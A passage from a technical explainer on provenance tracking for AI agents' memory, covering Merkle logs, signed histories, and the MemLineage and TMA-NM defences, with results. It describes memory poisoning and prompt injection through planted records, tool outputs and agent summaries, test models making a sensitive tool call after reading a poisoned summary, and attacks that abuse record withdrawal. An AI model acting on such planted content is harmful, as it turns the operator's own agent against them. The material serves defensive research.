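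Doubling the size of a full tree adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach could use about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present. A plain hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

Crosby and Wallach's log also lets a provider prove that a search result is complete, so a repair doesn't miss any links. The software labels each entry when it arrives and passes the labels up the tree. If the labels include an entry's parents, an operator can request every entry that lists r1 as a parent, along with a proof that the provider has left none out. The same method lets a provider delete old entries and prove that it deleted only those it was allowed to.

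These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest and that users pass on each signed summary as soon as they receive it. Otherwise the provider could show different people different versions of the log. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard for web security certificates, includes similar precautions. Outside parties check and sign the logs and may keep copies of them.

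Even a perfectly audited log can contain a false statement. The inclusion proof for entry 3 shows that someone logged the writing of r1, but not that Norda has closed. A log also cannot reveal an event that nobody submitted. If a tool fetched the false page without logging it, the tree would have no gap, because the next event would take the next place.

### Signing each step of a record's history

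A digital signature shows that whoever wrote an entry had a particular private key. In *The Case of the Fake Picasso*, Hasan, Sion and Winslett apply signatures to a document's whole history. In a signed provenance chain, everyone who changes the document signs a description of the change together with the previous step. Suppose an agent drafts Norda's supplier card, a buyer corrects the phone number and a manager approves it. If someone later removes the buyer's step, the manager's signature no longer matches the chain.

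A signature can't show whether the signer told the truth, and someone who steals a key can sign anything with it. The provenance chain also covers only one document, so a person can copy the text into a new document, sign it and start a new history with no trace of the old one. An agent does much the same, without bad intent, whenever it reads a web page and saves a summary in its own words.

### When an honest agent repeats a false claim

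MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou designed against planted memories, adds signatures and a Merkle log to its weighted links between records. It works as follows:

1. The writer signs each record, including its list of parents and its trust level.
2. The store adds a hash for the record to a Merkle log. Deleting a record adds another entry with the reason, so nobody can remove a record unnoticed.
3. When a search returns a record, the software checks its signature and its inclusion proof, and drops the record if either fails.
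4. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate checks whether any record that the action relies on has inherited an "untrusted" label from its ancestors. It can block the action, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace an untrusted value with one from a trusted source.

In the Norda store, r1 would be labelled untrusted because it came from a web page, and r4 would inherit that label. If the operator had classed cancellations as sensitive, the gate would have stopped a1 or referred it to a buyer.

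Ouyang and Hou compared this design with no defence and with signatures and a log alone.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer without a registered key plants a record | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A planted record arrives by a permitted route and gets the agent's signature | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises untrusted text and signs the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

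The middle column shows why signatures aren't enough. But each result comes from a fixed script that uses no language model and gives the same outcome every time. The results confirm that the software follows its own rules, but they don't measure how often such attacks would succeed against a real agent. Ouyang and Hou also assumed that the host machine, the private keys and the model's weights were secure. An intruder on the host could sign false records with the agent's real key.

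The tests of MemLineage with live models were small. In one session, a model summarised an untrusted document from a vendor, and in a later session it read only the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex then made the sensitive tool call in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model made the call, but with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28% respectively. GPT-5.2 never made the call, even without a defence.

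By default, MemLineage trusts a record that has no strong link, which let some attacks through in the scripted tests. Stricter settings stopped them, but refusing every sensitive action that relies on a record without parents also blocked a harmless instruction the user had stored directly.

Blocking an attack doesn't complete the user's task. Ouyang and Hou tested six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. They set the agent to trust this data, and without a defence all six attacks succeeded. MemLineage stopped all six, but with blocking alone the agent completed only two of the tasks. When its gate instead replaced the attacker's payee and amount with those on a trusted bill, the agent completed four. The researchers had specified which bill to trust, whereas a company would have to label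 its own trusted sources.

### Deciding by origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that a defence should not depend on finding the right derivation links, because an attacker can influence whether a link appears. The paper describes three ways untrusted content can come to look trustworthy: the agent restates it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted records appear to confirm each other.

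Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each record with its origin when the record enters the store. The label depends on the channel, such as the user, an approved tool or the open web, and not on claims in the record's text. Anything the agent or a tool produces from untrusted input stays untrusted, however much the wording changes. An action that relies on an untrusted value can go ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action.

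Louck tested five approaches with eight models. The table gives the share of attacks that led to a harmful action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Attack through the three routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Permission checks that assume the memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, so TMA-NM did not get its perfect score by blocking everything. When only an untrusted source supported a legitimate action, TMA-NM asked the user first.

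The 47% measures a simpler rule that Louck wrote in the style of MemLineage, not MemLineage itself. Under that rule, restating the content in these tests breaks the link to its source. MemLineage's coarse method would normally keep the link, because it treats every record from the latest search as a parent. Much like the sound rule, TMA-NM closes the gap by treating everything that went into a step as a possible influence. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from not leaving out parents, and a lineage system that did the same could share it.

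Louck tried a stricter lineage rule that refused any action with unclear provenance, including legitimate ones. It stopped all the attacks that relied on the agent's own summaries, but 74% of those that went through a trusted tool still succeeded, because the link to the tool was genuine. To stop these attacks, the store has to list the tool's inputs as parents too.

TMA-NM would have held back the cancellation of order a1 until two trusted sources confirmed the closure or a buyer approved the cancellation. It would not have prevented Thursday's wrong answer about contract C12, because it restricts an agent's actions, not what the agent tells people. An origin label also can't replace the lineage graph in a repair. The label "untrusted" applies to everything from the open web, so it doesn't show which records came from the false page about Norda.

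A program checked TMA-NM's rules in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots, and found no way for an unconfirmed untrusted record to cause an action. This result assumes that the origin labels are correct. Louck also tested what happens when an attacker takes over some of the trusted sources:

| Sources under the attacker's control | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
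|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% |
| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% |
| Two that share an origin, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two that share an origin, counted as one | 2 | 0% |

The last two rows show the same problem as two records that agree because both copied one web page. An operator has to know where the trusted sources get their data before counting them as independent.

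### Using the repair to destroy good records

An attacker can also use automatic withdrawal to remove good records. If many good records list a bad one as an ancestor, withdrawing the bad record and its descendants removes the good ones too. The attacker only needs many agents to read the bad record before someone discovers that it is false. Signatures and Merkle logs don't prevent this, because every link in the graph is genuine. The attacker could achieve the same effect by persuading an operator that a true and widely used record is false.

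The formula for the loss of derived records, 1 − (1 − p)^f, gives a first estimate of the damage, where p is again the share of bad sources and f is the number of source inputs per record.

| Source inputs per record | Loss if 0.1% of sources are bad | Loss if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 130 | 12.2% | 72.9% |
| 350 | 29.5% | 97.0% |

These figures assume that bad sources are spread at random, but an attacker would try to plant content that searches return often. Suppose one planted record appears in the context of 5% of all writes, and a typical digest depends on 20 writes, counting its own and those of its ancestors. If the appearances are independent, the chance that the digest descends from the planted record is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a single planted record could cause the loss of most digests.

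No published test seems to have measured how much an attacker could destroy in this way. *When Evidence Changes* notes that the studies of MemLineage and TMA-NM measure attack success and completed tasks, which wouldn't show how many good records a later withdrawal removes. The best indication is Ameur and colleagues' test without an attacker, where withdrawing a single message removed up to 24% of the derived records, a worst case that an attacker would aim for.

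*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies a related form of abuse in a memory whose entries many users share and can confirm or reject. If one rejection deleted an entry, anyone could wipe out good knowledge by rejecting everything. A rejection therefore only flags the entry, and the next eligible users who need it act as a panel. On a panel of 31, 12 rejections remove the entry and 20 acceptances clear it.

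Suppose honest reviewers wrongly reject a good entry 10% of the time, as in the paper's simulations, and do so independently of each other. The binomial formula then gives the chance that the panel removes the good entry:

| Hostile reviewers on the panel | Chance of losing a good entry |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 64% |

The panel works well with a few hostile reviewers but fails quickly as their number approaches 12, the number of rejections needed. Jiang and colleagues also found that wrongful removals are more common when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they are all agents running on the same model. A small company may not have 31 suitable reviewers, and an entry that few people need could stay in dispute for a long time. The calculation covers only the loss of a single entry, not of everything derived from it.

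Quarantined records can be restored if they were withdrawn wrongly, but the interruption may be all the attacker wants. For a large closure, it may be better to leave the records readable with a warning and block only the sensitive actions that rely on them. Jiang and colleagues similarly let a user use a flagged entry after personally confirming it. New records written from flagged ones need the same warning, or the false claim will spread while the operator is checking.

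Independent support protects good records such as r3, if the store has recorded that support. But it also gives an attacker a reason to plant two false pages instead of one, so that a false conclusion still appears supported after the operator removes the first. An operator should therefore count only support from trusted sources with separate origins, as TMA-NM does for actions.

A person can't review hundreds of descendants in every repair, but can check whether the record identified as the root fault is really false and whether the closure is unusually large. The software could automatically withdraw closures up to a set size and ask for approval to withdraw larger ones. An attacker could exploit this limit too, by giving a bad record so many descendants that its withdrawal has to wait for approval. The block on sensitive actions should therefore start immediately, before anyone reviews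 the withdrawal.

Smaller writing contexts reduce the danger in advance, because a planted record becomes a parent of fewer others. They work best if the agent also keeps untrusted facts out of digests that don't need them.

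## What does provenance cost in time, storage and model calls?

Provenance takes resources to capture on every write, to store, and to use in a repair. Capture can slow an ordinary database considerably, but it slows an agent very little because each write already involves a model call that takes much longer. For agents, the larger demands are storing old prompts and calling a model to rewrite records after a fault.

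### Eager and lazy capture

Software can capture provenance eagerly, while a query runs, or lazily, by working it out later from the query and its source data. Several database systems capture eagerly, in different ways:

- **Perm and GProM** rewrite the query so that each output row also carries the input rows it came from. A total over 1,000 rows then appears 1,000 times, once for each input.
- **ProvSQL** gives each output row a short identifier and stores its formula elsewhere as a circuit, with one gate for each source row and one for each operation.
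- **Titian** adds capture to Spark, which processes large datasets on many machines. It saves tables that link the records at the start and end of each processing stage.
- **Smoke** builds capture into the database engine itself, which writes down row numbers as it works.

The time added by recording provenance depends heavily on where the software writes the links. In *Smoke*, Psallidas and Wu (2018) measured at most 22% extra time on four of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard set of business queries. When they sent each link to a separate storage program instead, a simple grouping query took up to 250 times as long.

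Lazy capture puts off tracing provenance until someone asks for it, so that person waits longer for an answer. In one of Psallidas and Wu's tests, an analyst asked for more detail about one bar of a chart. The answer took 100 milliseconds on average with saved links and more than four seconds without them. That delay hardly matters for a repair that happens twice a year, so lazy capture can suit a database that keeps its queries and old data.

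*Provenance in Temporal Interaction Networks* (2021) describes a method called "replay lazy", which runs the normal software at full speed and reruns the relevant inputs through a logging copy only when someone needs the provenance. This method suits agents less well because a language model may write something different the second time. A rerun therefore can't show for certain what influenced the first text.

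### How much does capture slow a database?

*A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) presents another rewriting system, DataProv, and compares it with three older ones on a 1 GB TPC-H database. The table shows average running time as a multiple of the time without provenance.

| System | Six queries that all four systems can run | Five more queries | Eight others, mostly with nested queries |
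|---|---|---|---|
| DataProv | 2.0 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| GProM | 2.9 | 6.8 | not supported |
| Perm | 5.2 | 1.5 | 88 |
| ProvSQL | 62 | not supported | not supported |

ProvSQL's developers, by contrast, reported in *ProvSQL* (2025) that five of the same six queries took less than four times as long with provenance, on databases of 1 to 10 GB. The sixth, which computes eight totals and averages over the largest table, ran out of memory above 2 GB. That query may have raised the average of 62, but DataProv's developers found ProvSQL the slowest on every query it could run. They also extracted each system's rewritten queries and ran them directly in the database, which may have put ProvSQL at a disadvantage. Operators choosing between these systems should time them on their own queries.

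Provenance can also be far larger than the result it explains. For the five queries in the first group other than the one with eight totals, DataProv's formulas took up about 38 times as much space as the results at 1 GB. For another six queries, they took up about 2,200 times as much, because a single total can depend on a large part of a table. One query failed because its formula exceeded the database's 1 GB limit for a piece of text.

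The extra time that provenance tracking takes can also grow with a system's history. Amsterdamer and colleagues found that each run of their car dealer simulation took 7 seconds with provenance and 2.7 without it after 10 earlier runs, and 11.9 seconds with it and 3.8 without it after 100. In a simulation of weather stations, provenance added 16.5–35% to the running time, and this did not grow because results did not depend on earlier ones. An agent that writes new summaries from old ones is more like the car dealer simulation, because its results also depend on earlier ones.

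### Capture compared with a model call

A database may process millions of rows per second, so even a tiny overhead per link adds up, whereas an agent writes only a few records per model call. Ouyang and Hou timed MemLineage on one processor core and put a typical call to a large model at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds.

| Operation | Median time |
|---|---|
| Sign and store a record with its provenance | 0.21 ms |
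| Check one stored record | 0.08 ms |
| Check and label eight records from a search | 0.72 ms |
| Work out a trust label from eight parents | 0.001 ms |

One write and one search of this size together take 0.93 milliseconds, which is 0.1–0.9% of the time a model call takes. For comparison, Retro and Warp slowed realistic websites by about a quarter.

Proving that the log contains an entry could become slow in large stores. A proof took 0.016 milliseconds with 16 entries and 0.30 milliseconds with 256, so the time rose 18-fold while the log grew 16-fold. Ouyang and Hou attribute this to logarithmic growth, but that would only have doubled the time. The software probably recalculates most of the tree for every proof. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the log, one proof from a log of a million entries would take about 1.2 seconds. Saving the intermediate hashes should avoid the recalculation.

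MemLineage's optional judge takes much more time because it adds a model call of 0.1 to 1 second to each write. A million writes would need 28 to 278 hours of model time. Saving the full list of parents with each write, but judging their influence only when a repair needs it, takes less model time. In the test where withdrawing one message affected 58 derived records on average, the judge would then have to assess only those 58.

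Ameur and colleagues measured Linera, which also encrypts every record, on artificial stores of up to a million records.

| Store | Write | Read | Forget one message | Derived records affected (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 records, with only source records as parents | 0.19 ms | 0.17 ms | 7 ms | 9 |
| 100,000 records, with derived records also as parents | 0.16 ms | 1.36 ms | 60 ms | 13,023 |
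| 1 million records, with only source records as parents | 0.28 ms | 0.16 ms | 9 ms | 9 |

They did not test a store of a million records in which derived records were parents of other records. In such stores of 10,000 and 100,000 records, forgetting one message affected 13–14% of records. If that share held at a million, about 130,000 records would be affected, and the time to rewrite them would matter far more than the milliseconds in the table.

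Searching a million records took 326 milliseconds, about as long as a model call. The delay comes from scanning every embedding, not from provenance, and Ameur and colleagues expect a better search index to reduce it. In their run with a real model, Linera added 0.11 milliseconds per record, about 0.4 seconds in total, while the model took an hour and a half to write the memory.

### How much space do the links need?

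The total size of the parent lists is the number of derived records times the average number of parents per record times the size of an identifier. MemLineage's identifiers are 16 bytes, so the parent lists for one million derived records take up 1.6 GB if each record has 100 parents, or 64 MB if each has four.

The store only has to save each record's direct parents, because a program can find earlier ancestors by following the links. At about 25 direct parents per record, as in Ameur and colleagues' test with the smaller model, the parent lists take about 400 MB per million records. Listing all 167 source inputs for each record would take 2.7 GB per million.

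A parent list makes it easy to trace a record back to its sources. Finding descendants quickly also requires an index from each record to its children, which roughly doubles these figures. Shorter identifiers, such as the 4-byte ones Linera uses, cut the 1.6 GB to 400 MB. But if software picks a million 4-byte identifiers at random, about 116 pairs will match, so it has to check that each new one is unused.

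Other data soon takes up more space than the links. The table's figures are based on an assumed four bytes per token (a word or part of a word) and one prompt per record.

| Data for one million derived records | Size |
|---|---|
| Parent lists, 4 parents each | 64 MB |
| MemLineage's identifiers, hashes, signatures and times | about 170 MB |
| Parent lists, 100 parents each | 1.6 GB |
| Embeddings of 384 numbers, 4 bytes each | 1.5 GB |
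| Saved prompts of 8,000 tokens | 32 GB |
| Saved prompts of 100,000 tokens | 400 GB |

A prompt of 8,000 tokens is realistic, since Mem0's instructions for extracting facts are longer than that on their own. But the instructions are the same every time, so the store can save them once. If it also keeps every version of its records, it can save an ordered list of the versions in the prompt instead of their text. A program can then rebuild the prompt and check it against the context hash. This also leaves fewer copies of personal data for an operator to find after an erasure request.

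Old versions take up space too. A 2 KB supplier card that changes every day adds 730 KB a year, so 10,000 such cards add 7.3 GB. MemLineage's log only grows, since even a deletion adds an entry.

### Grouping copied data

Hand-curated databases, such as biologists' collections of facts about proteins, have a similar storage problem. Curators copy many entries from other databases and then correct them. In 2006, Buneman, Chapman and Cheney proposed logging the transaction, type of operation, new location and source location for each copy. They also described two ways to shorten the log.

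Suppose a person copies a supplier entry with ten fields into the manufacturer's database. The simplest log has 11 rows, one for the entry and one for each field. A log grouped by hierarchy needs one row, for the entry, because a program can infer that each field came from the matching field in the source. If the person later corrects the phone number, the log needs one more row for that exception.

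Grouping by transaction leaves out steps that have no lasting effect. If the person copies the entry from the wrong source and replaces it before saving, the simplest log has 22 rows. Grouping by transaction keeps only the last 11, and also grouping by hierarchy reduces them to one. The log no longer shows the first attempt, which doesn't matter if nobody read the entry before the person saved it.

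An agent's store could use both methods for data that a program copies unchanged. Fifty facts from the same model call could also share one parent list, since they were all generated from the same context. Database researchers are still finding more compact formats. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) reports that its format for joined tables was orders of magnitude smaller than an earlier one.

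### What repair costs

Finding the affected records is usually quick. Rewriting them takes longer, and the time depends on how much text was originally in the model's context. Ameur and colleagues measured this with the larger model on all ten conversations.

| Model calls | Whole sessions | Four-message windows |
|---|---|---|
| To write the memory | 272 | about 1,500 (estimated from the number of messages) |
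| To rewrite it after withdrawing 1% of messages | 169 | 57 |
| To rewrite it after withdrawing 10% of messages | 272 | 498 |

Rewriting the sessions on one high-end GPU took 19 minutes after the 1% withdrawal and 27 minutes after the 10% withdrawal. The first repair repeated less than 4% of the original model calls with small windows and 62% with whole sessions.

Small windows still need more calls overall unless repairs are frequent. They use about 1,230 more calls before any repair and save 112 in each repair of the smaller kind, so they would make up the difference after about 11 such repairs. Their calls are much shorter, though, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in calls. Replaying only the affected steps of an agent's session saves calls in a similar way.

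### What can an operator delete?

Deleting old provenance saves space but limits later repairs.

| Deleted data | Repairs that still work | Repairs that no longer work |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | Finding and withdrawing descendants | Replaying a step, or judging again which inputs mattered |
| Old versions of records | Withdrawing the current version | Restoring an earlier value |
| Links from a deleted record with no remaining descendants | All repairs to records still in use | Restoring the deleted record's history |
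| Links to records still in use | Repairs that don't depend on those links | Finding everything derived from an older fault |

The third deletion is safe if the operator will never need to restore the record and keeps a separate log of outside actions. The fourth is the most dangerous. If the manufacturer deletes links after 90 days and discovers on day 120 that r1 is false, the link from r1 to r4 is already gone, so a repair would leave the lapsed contract in use. The repair would also miss a report that an agent wrote from r4 last week, even though the link from r4 to the report still exists.

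A store should therefore keep a record's parent list for as long as the record is in use. Parent lists take up only 64 to 400 MB per million records, so deleting them sooner would save little space. It makes more sense to delete prompts after a set time, because they take up much more space and a repair can withdraw records without them.

If the number of links becomes a problem, the store can make them less detailed instead of deleting them. For example, it could replace r4's parent list with "something that run 17 wrote". A repair of r1 would still reach r4, but so would a repair of any other note from that run. This causes more collateral deletion but no new leaks, as long as the store still lists every run that contributed.

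Removing a deleted note from the middle of a chain can take more space than keeping an empty entry with its identifier and links. If the note had 25 parents and 25 children, the store would have to link every parent directly to every child, replacing 50 links with as many as 625.

An operator who knows the provenance questions in advance can save only the answers. Smoke can leave out links that the planned questions don't need. *Ariadne*, a system for analysing large graphs, answers some provenance questions while the analysis is still running. This took 1.3 times as long as running the analysis without provenance, compared with 8 times for the traditional approach. Limiting provenance in this way doesn't work for an agent's store that has to support repairs, because nobody knows in advance which web page will turn out to be false.
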